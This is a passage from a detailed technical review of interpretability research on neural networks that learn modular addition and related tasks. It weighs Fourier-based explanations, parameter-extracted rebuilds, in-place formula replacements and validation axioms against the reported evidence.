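In one check, Gromov calculated φa + φb minus the output phase for each trained neuron, which should be zero. The values clustered strongly around zero, and more tightly with the training method AdamW than with plain gradient descent. This is good evidence for the formula because the phase rule keeps the useful term from cancelling out, and even neurons with perfect waves would add only noise if their output phases were unrelated to their input phases.

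Another check used the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics, to test how close each neuron's weights came to a single wave. It splits the weights into frequencies and finds each frequency's share of the total energy (the sum of the squared weights). The score is the sum of the squares of those shares. It is 1 if one frequency has all the energy and ½ if two have half each. The average score rose during training, and rose faster around the time the network began to solve new examples. It stayed below the formula's score, which Gromov attributed to "quite a bit of noise" in the trained weights. More data and longer training narrowed the gap.

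Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust individual phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance. Swaroop's ReLU networks similarly reached high accuracy when trained with 96 neurons, whereas the cosine formula reaches 58.5% at that width. A trained network therefore differs from one built from Gromov's formula with random phases, even if each of its neurons fits the formula. Gromov's claim of "complete interpretability" is somewhat overstated, since the formula doesn't specify how the phases of different neurons are coordinated.

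Gromov's algebra covers squared activations, but many trained networks use ReLU. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives a reason to think the difference is minor. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. When the phases are evenly spread, the x parts cancel, leaving only the |x| parts, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x. In a trained ReLU network, replacing ReLU with |x|, x² or x⁴ left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, roughly chance for p = 23. This supports using the square as a stand-in for ReLU, but it isn't separate evidence for waves, because the lookup table with one neuron per pair of numbers would also keep working with x² and fail with x³.

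### Longer sums, products and polynomials

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), by Gromov and three colleagues, extends the formula to adding S numbers. The network raises each neuron's total to the power S instead of squaring it. The useful term is again the one in which all the phases cancel. But the number of unwanted terms grows exponentially with S, and so does the width needed to average them out.

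They used logarithms for multiplication. If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number g, modulo p. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents modulo p − 1. With p = 5 and g = 2, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². The exponents add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹ = 2, which matches 3 × 4 = 12 modulo 5. The formula for addition therefore works for multiplication once the numbers are reordered by exponent, with one extra neuron to handle zero. Gromov had trained networks to multiply in 2023 but hadn't found a formula for their weights.

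The researchers then trained networks on both tasks and concluded that the weights were "qualitatively similar" to the formula's. Their evidence was the inverse participation ratio, which was low before training and much higher afterwards, compared with 1 for the formula. For the multiplication network (500 neurons, p = 97), they reordered the weights by exponent before calculating the scores. This result is more persuasive than the one for addition because they used the formula to determine the order in which to look for the waves.

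The measure captures only how close each set of weights is to a single wave. It ignores the phases, so a network could score 1 and still be unable to add. Gromov had checked the phase rule separately for sums of two numbers. The 2024 comparison supports the wave part of the formula for longer sums and for products, but does not test the phase rule in those cases.

The same paper shows that some weights solve a task but aren't found by training. A polynomial such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97 is a sum of products, so the researchers could join multiplying networks to an adding one. Their hand-built networks scored 100% on all six polynomials they tried, which were of a kind they describe as unlearnable by ordinary training. In their training experiments, a network learned (4a + b²)³ modulo 97 perfectly. When they added the term ab to the formula, the network memorised every training example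 but scored only 2.27% on new ones. A good formula for modular addition therefore doesn't by itself show that training arrives at it.

### Why training might arrive at these weights

Several papers from 2026 try to close this gap by deriving the formula's features from the training process. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a competition inside each neuron. At the start, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the amount by which the phases break the phase rule. While the weights are small, the sizes change at approximately these rates:

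rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

Frequencies don't appear in each other's equations, so each one grows independently. Growth is fastest when D is near zero and the waves are already large, and training also pushes D towards zero. A frequency that starts slightly ahead therefore increases its lead until it dominates the neuron. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase error comes to dominate.

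Those networks used the same weights for both inputs. Most of the same researchers studied separate weights, as in Gromov's network, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They prove that, with probability one, each neuron goes from a random start to a single frequency and phases that obey the rule. Across neurons, every frequency is equally likely and the phases are uniformly random. This is nearly Gromov's recipe, including the random phases, which had seemed chosen to simplify the algebra. The theorem assumes squared activations and training on every possible pair, and its account of how the waves form also assumes that the network's outputs are still small.

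One objection to such proofs is that they describe the weights as waves from the outset. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, point out that training need not discover waves just because a network can represent addition with them. They start from the training data instead and derive the waves from the structure of the addition table. For a fixed a, the table matches each b with the answer a + b, which is a shift by a places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the main part of the training update handles each frequency separately.

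They also used the method to predict what networks would learn on XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. For this task, the data implies a different set of basic patterns, the Hadamard patterns, which take only two values. The trained networks did develop neurons dominated by these patterns. I find this more convincing than another derivation of the waves, because the answer for modular addition was already known.

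Wang and colleagues also tested their simplified equations on individual neurons. With p = 7, they followed 50 neurons from the same starting weights under the equations and under real training. About half developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. That is well above the one in three expected from guessing among three equally likely frequencies, but the test was small. The equations keep only the largest terms of the update, and the researchers don't claim the equations hold throughout training.

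A neuron also doesn't have to end up with one wave. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with a single ReLU neuron. If the starting weights activate the neuron only for the pair (0, 0), and its output weights favour wrong answers for that pair, training lowers the neuron's total until it reaches zero. ReLU then outputs 0 for every input, and the weights stop changing, with their energy spread equally over all nonzero frequencies. For p = 97, each frequency has about 2% of the energy. Starting weights of this kind have a positive probability, so the failure isn't confined to one specially chosen set.

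This shows that the theorem of He and colleagues can't simply be carried over to ReLU. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a squared activation, because that activation doesn't output zero for negative totals. But one neuron can't learn modular addition by itself, and Memana left out weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that many of the trained networks used. In a wide network, a few neurons without a clear wave may hardly matter.

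Together, the theories make it more plausible that the formula describes trained networks and isn't just one of many possible solutions. They give a reason to expect single waves and matching phases in networks that nobody has examined, at least under conditions close to those of the proofs. But researchers still have to measure which frequencies and phases a particular network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, for instance, compared networks trained for p = 31 with different learning rules. A network trained with one of the alternative rules relied on its leading frequencies, as the standard network did, but spread that reliance over more of them.

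## Modular-addition weights rebuilt from measured frequencies and phases

The second of Swaroop's two constructions, from March 2026, is the clearest example of a parameter-extracted rebuild. Swaroop applied it to networks that had learned to add and to networks that had not, and some of the rebuilt networks were far more accurate than their originals.

### Networks trained partly on wrong answers

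The main networks were of the kind described earlier, with p = 97 and 256 ReLU neurons, but some of their training sets contained wrong answers. Swaroop set the share of wrong answers at seven levels, from 0% to 30% in steps of five percentage points, and trained 15 networks at each level from different starting weights. The test pairs always had correct answers. A network that has to memorise many wrong answers may never learn the rule, so Swaroop could look for the rule's waves in a network that fails on the test pairs.

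Swaroop saved each network at two points. The first was memorisation, when the network first reproduced 99% of the answers in its training set, including wrong ones. The second was the end of training, when the network had either passed 99.9% accuracy on the test pairs or gone 50,000 steps without improving.

In the clean networks, which had no wrong answers in training, the weights for a and b are close to square waves. In one network the two levels were about ±0.45, and intermediate weights occurred only next to the jumps. The output weights repeat at the same frequency but aren't square waves.

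The match isn't perfect. A true square wave of frequency k is a cosine of frequency k plus smaller ones at 3k, 5k and so on, with relative heights of 1/3, 1/5 and so on. In the wider trained networks, the waves at 3k and 5k had relative heights of 0.22 and 0.07. Waves that a square wave doesn't contain had heights of 0.04 to 0.06, so the wave at 5k barely stands out.

Swaroop identifies the neurons that matter by dividing the height of each neuron's strongest wave by the average height of all its waves, and calls a neuron structured if this ratio is above 7.5. In the clean networks, about 233 of the 256 neurons are structured. Their output phases follow the phase rule almost exactly, and the network keeps 99.9% accuracy when the other neurons are switched off.

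Swaroop found square waves only with ReLU, but ReLU alone can't explain them. The networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also use ReLU but learned smooth cosines. Those networks had a smaller p, used the same weights for both inputs and, in the main experiments, were trained on every pair. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

### Four numbers per neuron

The recipe starts with a discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of 97 weights into waves and gives the height and phase of each. Swaroop finds the strongest wave in a neuron's weights for a and records its frequency k. Three phases follow, one each from the weights for a, for b and for the outputs. The recipe discards everything else, including the weaker waves, the heights and the biases, and writes these weights in their place:

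- from the number a: sign(cos(2πka/97 − φa))
- from the number b: sign(cos(2πkb/97 − φb))
- to the candidate answer c: cos(2πkc/97 − φout)

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1, so applying it to a cosine produces a square wave. Swaroop also tried cosines throughout and square waves throughout.

Suppose a neuron has frequency 5 and phases of 40° for a, 100° for b and 145° for the outputs. For a = 10 the angle is 360° × 5 × 10/97 − 40°, or about 146°. Its cosine is negative, so the rebuilt weight is −1, regardless of the trained weight. By the phase rule, the output phase should be 40° + 100° = 140°, so this neuron is off by 5°. The recipe does not correct this error. An error of δ multiplies the neuron's useful signal by cos δ, so 5° reduces the signal by only 0.4%.

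The recipe is a test because Swaroop measured the output phase instead of setting it to φa + φb. Setting it would have produced a clean-room network, and those reach 98.5% accuracy at this width with random phases, so even an untrained network would have yielded a working rebuild. With the measured phase, the rebuild works only if the output phases in the original network are roughly φa + φb. As a control, Swaroop applied the recipe to random weights, and the rebuilt networks got about 1 answer in 97 right, no better than guessing.

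### What the rebuilt networks scored

The table gives the average accuracy on the test pairs for four of the seven levels.

| Wrong training answers | Original, end of training | Rebuilt, end of training | Original, at memorisation | Rebuilt, at memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% | 0.04% | 72.9% |
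| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

At the levels in between, the originals' final accuracy fell to 92.7% with 5% wrong answers, 55.2% with 10% and 20.7% with 15%.

The clean result is the least surprising, but it shows that the measured frequencies and phases carry useful information beyond the phase rule. The rebuilt network gets 0.08% of the answers wrong, while clean-room networks of the same width and wave shape get 1.5% wrong. They differ only in their frequencies and phases, so the improvement must come from those. This fits Gromov's suggestion that training coordinates the phases of different neurons.

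### Better than the original, and therefore a poor copy

When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the rebuilt network and the original differed so much in accuracy that they could agree on at most 4.6% of the test pairs. The original had learned nearly all the answers in its training set, about 850 of which were wrong. The rebuilt network gets almost every sum right, so it can't reproduce many of those wrong answers, and the explanation behind it doesn't cover how the original stored them.

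The original networks also do worse than guessing. Guessing would get about 68 of the roughly 6,600 test pairs right, but the clean networks got almost none right at the memorisation stage. Something in their weights lowers the correct answer's score, and the recipe discards it along with everything else it doesn't measure.

The accuracy of a rebuilt network measures how well the explained algorithm solves the task when given the measured numbers, not how closely the rebuild copies the original network. Even networks trained without wrong answers can be less accurate than their rebuilds. With p = 61, such networks fell short of near-perfect accuracy, probably because their training sets were so small, while their rebuilds came close to 100%.

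Networks with squared activations don't learn square waves, yet square-wave rebuilds of them reach 100% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the originals. About 47% of the neurons in the originals are dead, meaning that their input weights are all practically zero. The rebuilding method ignores the height of each wave, so it measures the faint wave left in each dead neuron and replaces it with a full-height one. Leaving these neurons out of the rebuilt network doesn't change its accuracy.

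Accuracy doesn't reliably identify the shape of the waves in the ReLU networks either. Three clean networks that had learned square waves scored 99.9% when rebuilt with square input waves and 100.0% when rebuilt with cosines. At 30% wrong answers, square waves scored higher, 95.8% against 94.3%. But they also scored higher than cosines in the clean-room networks, which copy nothing, so the reason may be that they add better, not that they are closer to the original. The evidence for square waves comes from inspecting the trained weights.

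### Why the recipe fails for tanh

The opposite failure occurs with tanh, an S-shaped activation that runs from −1 to 1. Networks with tanh reached 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilds reached only 0.8%, even though about 251 of the 256 neurons had a wave structure, more than with ReLU.

The tanh version probably failed because it has no biases. Tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). If both of a neuron's input waves shift by half a turn, their total changes sign, and so does the neuron's activation. But the sum of the angles A and B shifts by a full turn, so cos(A + B), on which the useful signal depends, stays the same. When the phases are spread evenly, each case is matched by an equally common one with the opposite activation, and the useful signal averages out to zero. A layer of such neurons with pure waves and no biases therefore can't add, whatever its output phases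 are. The activations x and x³, which also failed when swapped into a trained ReLU network, are odd functions too.

A trained tanh network can get around this with a bias, which moves the total away from zero to where the curve bends. Tanh bends downwards above zero and upwards below it, so neurons with positive and negative biases would produce useful signals of opposite sign. To correct for this, one group would need output phases half a turn away from the usual rule. This matches Swaroop's finding that the output phase in tanh networks is either φa + φb or half a turn from it. Swaroop leaves the tanh algorithm to future work, but restoring the biases in a tanh rebuild would be an easy test of this explanation.

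The same omission is harmless for ReLU at the end of training, because ReLU's useful signal doesn't depend on a bias. A rebuild may therefore fail because the recipe left out a detail the waves need to work, not because the waves are absent or irrelevant.

### Was the algorithm already there?

In the memorisation results, the clean network gets no test pairs right, but a network built from four numbers per neuron gets 85% of them right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm "that was already there" rather than discovering one. Alternatively, the recipe itself may supply part of the solution.

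Early structure is not strong evidence on its own. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 small transformers on modular multiplication and related tasks. All 179 that learned the rule had memorised their training sets first, so anything that appears by the time of memorisation will precede generalisation, whether or not the two are related. Partly for this reason, Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim to have found a causal precursor of grokking, and now compares every measurement with untrained networks. Swaroop's result passes this kind of comparison, because rebuilds from random weights performed only at chance.

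However, the waves are very faint at memorisation. No ReLU neuron counts as structured, and the average score is 2.57, compared with 14.4 at the end of training and about 2.4 for random weights. Only 41 of the 256 neurons (16%) have the same strongest frequency in all three of their lists of weights, though this is far more than the 0.04% expected by chance. A clean-room network of 41 neurons would get between 19% and 44% of answers right, and noise from the other 215 neurons would lower its accuracy further.

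Most of the 85% must therefore come from neurons whose lists peak at different frequencies. This makes sense if the recipe reads all three phases at the frequency it took from a, and if the phases at that frequency have already begun to line up, even where the wave is weak. If each phase came from a different frequency, the phases would have no reason to follow a common rule.

The theories of training described earlier predict this, because the phases of each frequency align whether or not that frequency ends up dominating the neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the memorising network as a "perturbed Fourier solution", in which all of a neuron's frequencies are still growing. Weight decay later removes the frequencies that do not become dominant.

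If this is right, the trained network supplies partly aligned phases at many frequencies, and the recipe keeps one frequency per neuron, deletes the others and raises the one it kept to full amplitude. The recipe also tolerates large phase errors. If every output phase were off by a random amount of up to 90° in either direction, neurons would still produce, on average, 64% of the ideal signal. By the same signal-to-noise estimate as for the clean-room networks, 256 such neurons would get about two thirds of the answers right.

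Swaroop measured part of the recipe's contribution by restoring the learned heights and biases, which makes the rebuild a closer copy. This hardly affects accuracy at the end of training, but accuracy at memorisation falls to between 37% and 63%, depending on the shape of the waves and the share of wrong answers. For clean networks with square input waves, it drops from 85% to 55%. Those 30 points come entirely from the recipe, which sets the heights to 1 and the biases to 0. Swaroop attributes the drop to the heights and biases not yet being suitable at this stage. That is surely true, but the network was also using them in its computation.

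The memorising network already seems to contain much of the information needed to write the algorithm down. It doesn't yet contain the full algorithm, because it doesn't yet use a single frequency with equal heights.

The claim has stronger support for networks at the end of training. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks for p = 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. They kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the matching waves in its input weights. They didn't reset the heights or write in ideal waves, so their procedure adds less than Swaroop's. Even with 80% wrong answers, the reduced network was almost perfectly accurate on test pairs, while the discarded frequencies, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the weights contained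 the rule and that memorised answers were masking it.

Liu and Lu point out that their filter relies on knowing in advance that the task calls for waves. To avoid relying on this, they tried ranking whole neurons by connection strength and removing the weak ones, but that recovered much less. The two parts of the network also don't add up to the original, because the activation function isn't linear. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) had more success removing whole neurons. Removing the least wave-like ones erased the memorised wrong answers and left test accuracy high, but those networks were already close to 100% on the test pairs before the removal.

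In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) ran a test without writing in any waves. At intervals during training, they fitted a fresh output layer to a network's hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. In all 20 networks (p = 31, 512 ReLU neurons), the fresh layer first reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500. The networks' own output layers reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The hidden layer was therefore good enough for addition thousands of updates before the network could add, which supports the general idea behind Swaroop's reading.

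However, the hidden layer was also still improving between updates 4,500 and 12,000, when the share of its activity that depends only on the sum of a and b rose from about 2% to about 12%. This looks more like a layer being built gradually after memorisation than a finished one being refined. The order was also reversed in the transformers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained, where the fresh output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network itself in all 30 runs.

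Rebuilding a network trained on entirely random answers would be a further control, and would help to settle how much of the 85% comes from the recipe. It would show what memorisation alone does to the phases, which Swaroop's random weights can't show because they were never trained. Wang and colleagues calculate that when a share α of the answers is random, the main push towards matching waves is multiplied by 1 − α. (They assume small weights and a smooth activation, so the result may not carry over exactly to ReLU.) At 30% wrong answers most of the push remains, which would explain why the rebuilds still work, and at 100% it vanishes. If the theory is right, a rebuild of a network trained only on random answers should do no better than guessing.

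## Formulas swapped into a working network

A rebuild like Swaroop's replaces every weight at once, so if it fails, it is hard to tell which step of the explanation is wrong. In-place replacement can narrow this down because the researcher swaps in the formula for one part at a time.

The rest of the network needs to stay as trained, because a good score after retraining may have little to do with the formula. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced attention heads in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with short programs, then trained the network further to repair the damage. This restored the behaviour almost exactly, but the network had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani changed the training to prevent this, a later head took over the work.

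### A transformer that adds modulo 113

The standard case is a transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues. It takes three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where 512 ReLU neurons process it. Output weights then turn the neurons' activations into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and measured the loss on the rest.

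The embedding contains strong waves at only six frequencies. The later stages rely on five of them, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each key frequency k, the three stages of the algorithm can be written exactly, with w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the neurons multiply these values and combine the products:
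   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights bring in each candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The output weights also add up the five frequencies, and the sum peaks at the correct answer.

The last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be weights. This step uses only two quantities per frequency from the neurons, ten in all. Each is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, called a direction. If the explanation is right, nothing else the neurons compute should matter much to the answer.

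The multiplication is harder, because weights by themselves only scale and add. Attention does part of it. Each head divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is a sigmoid of the difference between a value for a and a value for b. Those values follow a wave of a single frequency. If the sigmoid were a straight line, the share would have the form ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is the wave. Let v(a) and v(b) be what the head copies from the two positions. Its output is then v(a) times the share plus v(b) times the remainder, which comes to

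½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b))

Since v also consists of waves, multiplying out the last term gives products such as g(a)v(b), which the identities require. Two of the four heads work this way. The other two have opposite attention patterns, and together they only amplify the embedding's waves.

### The loss after each change

Nanda and colleagues tested these claims by changing one thing at a time in the trained network.

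| Change to the network | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Straight line in place of the attention heads' sigmoid | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −12% |
| Fitted polynomials in place of 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
| Neurons cut down to the terms cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Neurons' output cut down to the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Ten directions removed, everything else kept | 5.27 | 22 million times higher |
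| Logits cut down to their key-frequency components | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
| Five cosine terms in place of all logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | −80% |

Each polynomial describes a neuron's activation with waves in a, waves in b and products of the two, all at one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation across pairs of numbers. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

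Without its ten directions, the network has a higher loss than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those directions makes it perform slightly better than the original network. This is strong evidence that its answers depend on them.

The other losses in the table are all tiny. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million. Performance recovered is almost useless at this scale, because a replacement could raise the loss 200,000-fold, to 0.05, and still score 99% when the baseline is the network with the ten directions removed.

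Relative changes in loss have the opposite fault of making tiny effects look large. The network also has a skip connection, which carries the attention layer's output around the neurons and straight to the output weights. Setting it to zero raises the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times the original. Nanda and colleagues still leave the skip connection out of their explanation, because the loss remains very low and the accuracy doesn't change. That is reasonable, but by the same standard a 77% improvement in loss is also negligible.

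### When the loss goes down

The 77% improvement shows that the discarded terms did not improve the network's performance. Nanda and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the network computes its logits through the trigonometric identities. But the trained network does compute the discarded terms, so a formula without them is a less exact copy. The same is true of Swaroop's rebuilds that outperformed their originals.

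Replacing the neurons with the full polynomials reproduces the original loss to within 3%. These polynomials include waves in a alone and in b alone, which have no direct role in the last step of the algorithm. Dropping the unneeded terms lowers the loss by 77%, so the trimmed version adds better than the original network but copies it less closely. The unneeded terms are probably by-products of multiplying with ReLU neurons, like the eight unwanted terms in Gromov's formula, and the trained network may cancel them only in part.

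A low loss can also come from the formula alone. As long as their heights are positive, the five cosines give the correct answer the highest logit on every input, whatever network they replace. Larger heights widen the margins and lower the loss further. If the original network had been the lookup table described earlier, with a logit of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, the best-fitting five cosines would still get every sum right. But they would explain only about 9% (5/56) of the variance in the table's logits, because a single spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. In the trained network they explain 95%, which is evidence against a lookup table that the drop in loss doesn't provide.

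### Fitted numbers and untouched neurons

The formulas contain numbers that came from the network. Nanda and colleagues chose the heights of the five cosines by least squares, which makes the total squared error as small as possible. Adjusting five numbers gives little freedom to fit about 1.4 million logits (113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs), so the close match must come mainly from the cosines themselves.

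The neuron polynomials have more free parameters. A polynomial with a constant, four single waves and four products has nine coefficients, or about 3,900 across 433 neurons. Nine is still few compared with the 12,769 activations that each polynomial describes. But the explanation predicts only which terms occur in a neuron, not how large their coefficients are, so the replacement tests the form of the polynomials and takes the coefficients from the network.

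Nanda and colleagues tested the sizes in a separate measurement. In the identity for cos(w(a + b)), the coefficients of the two products are equal in size and opposite in sign. They measured the neurons' activations along the corresponding direction for frequency 14 and found coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. For frequency 42 they found 64.6 and −68.5. The procedure did not force these pairs to match, which makes the result more convincing than the replacement itself. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

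The remaining 79 neurons, 15% of the layer, ran as trained in the polynomial test because no single frequency explained enough of their variance. The 3% figure is therefore no evidence about what they do. They are unlikely to be doing something entirely separate. The ten directions account for nearly all of the output weights, so whatever these neurons compute has to reach the logits mostly through the same ten sums. A researcher could find out how much they contribute by silencing the other 433 neurons and measuring the loss, which would also provide a proper baseline for the polynomials.

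Nanda later reviewed the project on the page of its first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and acknowledged that the team hadn't fully understood some details of even this small model.

Four more networks trained from different starting weights gave similar results, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered the losses from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The fit was looser in some variants. Nanda and colleagues trained one network on 80% of the pairs, and it had only two key frequencies. Cosines at those frequencies explained just 63.9% of the variance of its logits, but the network still got more than 99.95% of sums right, which is practically as accurate as the main network.

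### A language-model layer rewritten in English

Explanations of language models are usually written in sentences rather than formulas. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such sentences are exact enough to replace part of a network. They used the neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model.

Because of superposition, few neurons in a language model have one clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original layer using 32,768 units, only 32 of which are active at a time. A language model read passages that activated each unit and wrote a one-sentence explanation of the unit. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read each explanation with a new passage and rated how strongly the unit should respond to the last word or word fragment. Paulo and Belrose replaced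 the units' real activations with these predictions and left the rest of the transcoder and Pythia unchanged. This took 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

The original model had a loss of 3.19. When Paulo and Belrose predicted all activations from the explanations, the loss rose to the level of an early version of Pythia, saved after 10–15% of its training. Setting the layer's output to zero raised the loss by about as much. Using the explanations therefore recovered almost none of the lost performance, and predicting that every unit was silent would have worked almost as well. When they replaced only some units, chosen at random, the loss was even higher than with the whole layer's output set to zero.

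The explanatory sentences caused only part of the damage. The transcoder alone, with its real activations, reduced the model to the level of a version saved after 25% of training. Most of the trouble with the sentences came from false alarms, which are predictions that a silent unit is active. The predictions correctly identified silent units about 80% of the time. Because more than 32,700 units are silent at any moment, a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms, and even a 1% error rate would produce more than 300, compared with only 32 units that are really active.

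Paulo and Belrose tried to correct this by rescaling the predictions so that each unit was active about as often, and as strongly, as in a large sample of text. This removed many false alarms but also many correct detections. The rewritten layer clearly beat the zero baseline only when they took the target distribution from the real activations on the test passages, so the predictions relied partly on the network they were supposed to replace.

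Explanations written as programs have done better than those written as sentences. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to write Python functions that predict which earlier words an attention head attends to, then used the functions in place of the heads' own attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by as little as 16% on average, which is a rise of about 0.15 in loss.

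But they replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those attend mainly to the first word of the text, so the network can often do without them. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, the programs did no better than setting the same heads to zero until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, the programs did better at every replacement level tested. The programs are also fairly generic. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head.

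### Replacing one step and replacing everything before it

Nanda and colleagues swapped in each formula separately, so its input came from trained parts of the network. If several formulas feed into one another, small errors may add up. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes axioms for testing an explanation's steps both individually and in sequence.

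They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. The network's state after a step is a list of numbers, while the explanation's state may be a list of angles or logical clauses, so the researcher also has to supply a translation in each direction. There are four main axioms:

- **Component equivalence:** starting from the network's own state, one step of the explanation leads to the same next state as the network.
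- **Prefix equivalence:** starting from the input, the explanation reaches the same state as the network after each step.
- **Component replaceability:** swapping one step of the explanation into the network doesn't change the final answer.
- **Prefix replaceability:** swapping in all steps up to a given point doesn't change the final answer.

(A stricter axiom, which they leave to future work, requires that turning the explanation back into a network reproduce the original weights exactly.)

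Each axiom has an error rate, the share of inputs on which it fails. For replaceability, the error rate is 100% minus the agreement, so correcting one of the network's mistakes counts as an error. This makes no difference for a network that never makes mistakes.

The prefix axioms are needed because the component axioms guarantee little about a long chain. If each of 20 steps fails to match on 1% of inputs, the whole chain may fail on up to 20% of them, and after 100 steps there is no guarantee at all. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues couldn't derive even a limit this weak without further assumptions.

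The main test case is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses that each join two conditions with "or", such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each problem had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments to check. The transformer got 99.76% of test problems right.

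According to the explanation, the first layer sorts the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula, and the output is yes if any of the 34 is active. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the neurons' rules. The first lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The second uses small decision trees, in which an assignment can also switch a neuron off.

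| Part of the explanation | Internal state doesn't match | Answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses from the first layer | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Neurons, lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The lists predict the neurons' activity much less accurately than the decision trees but work better as replacements. Both mismatch rates are so high because a match requires all 34 neurons to be right. A researcher who looked only at the answers would choose the lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately.

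For the neuron replacements, Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but they set the activation to 2 for every neuron that the rules predicted to be active. When they used 0.5 instead, the share of changed answers rose to 24.9% for the decision trees and 13.5% for the lists. The trained network may need the combined activation of several moderately active neurons to reach a yes, but the explanation replaces this sum with a simple "or", so any one active neuron is enough.

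The 4.2% in the first row is surprising, since the clauses matched on every formula tested and replacing more of the network changed fewer answers. The trained second layer probably relies on small details that are lost when it receives an averaged representation of each clause, while the handwritten rules for that layer need only the clauses. An explanation's early steps can therefore change more answers when combined with trained layers than when combined with the explanation's own later steps.

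To show what the component axioms miss, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in the explanation's first step with random ones. About 9.5% of formulas then had at least one wrong clause. The component error rates for the later steps didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own correct state. The error rate of the decision-tree version, run from start to finish, rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

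Palumbo and colleagues regard the experiments by Nanda and colleagues as evidence for the component axioms only, so they ran the missing prefix tests on the modular-addition network. They found no mismatch on any test pair, but this result depends on what counts as the same state. For the step that produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), they treated two states as equal if both led to the same later results, so the test of the internal state largely repeats the test of the answer. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the states failed to match on every input.
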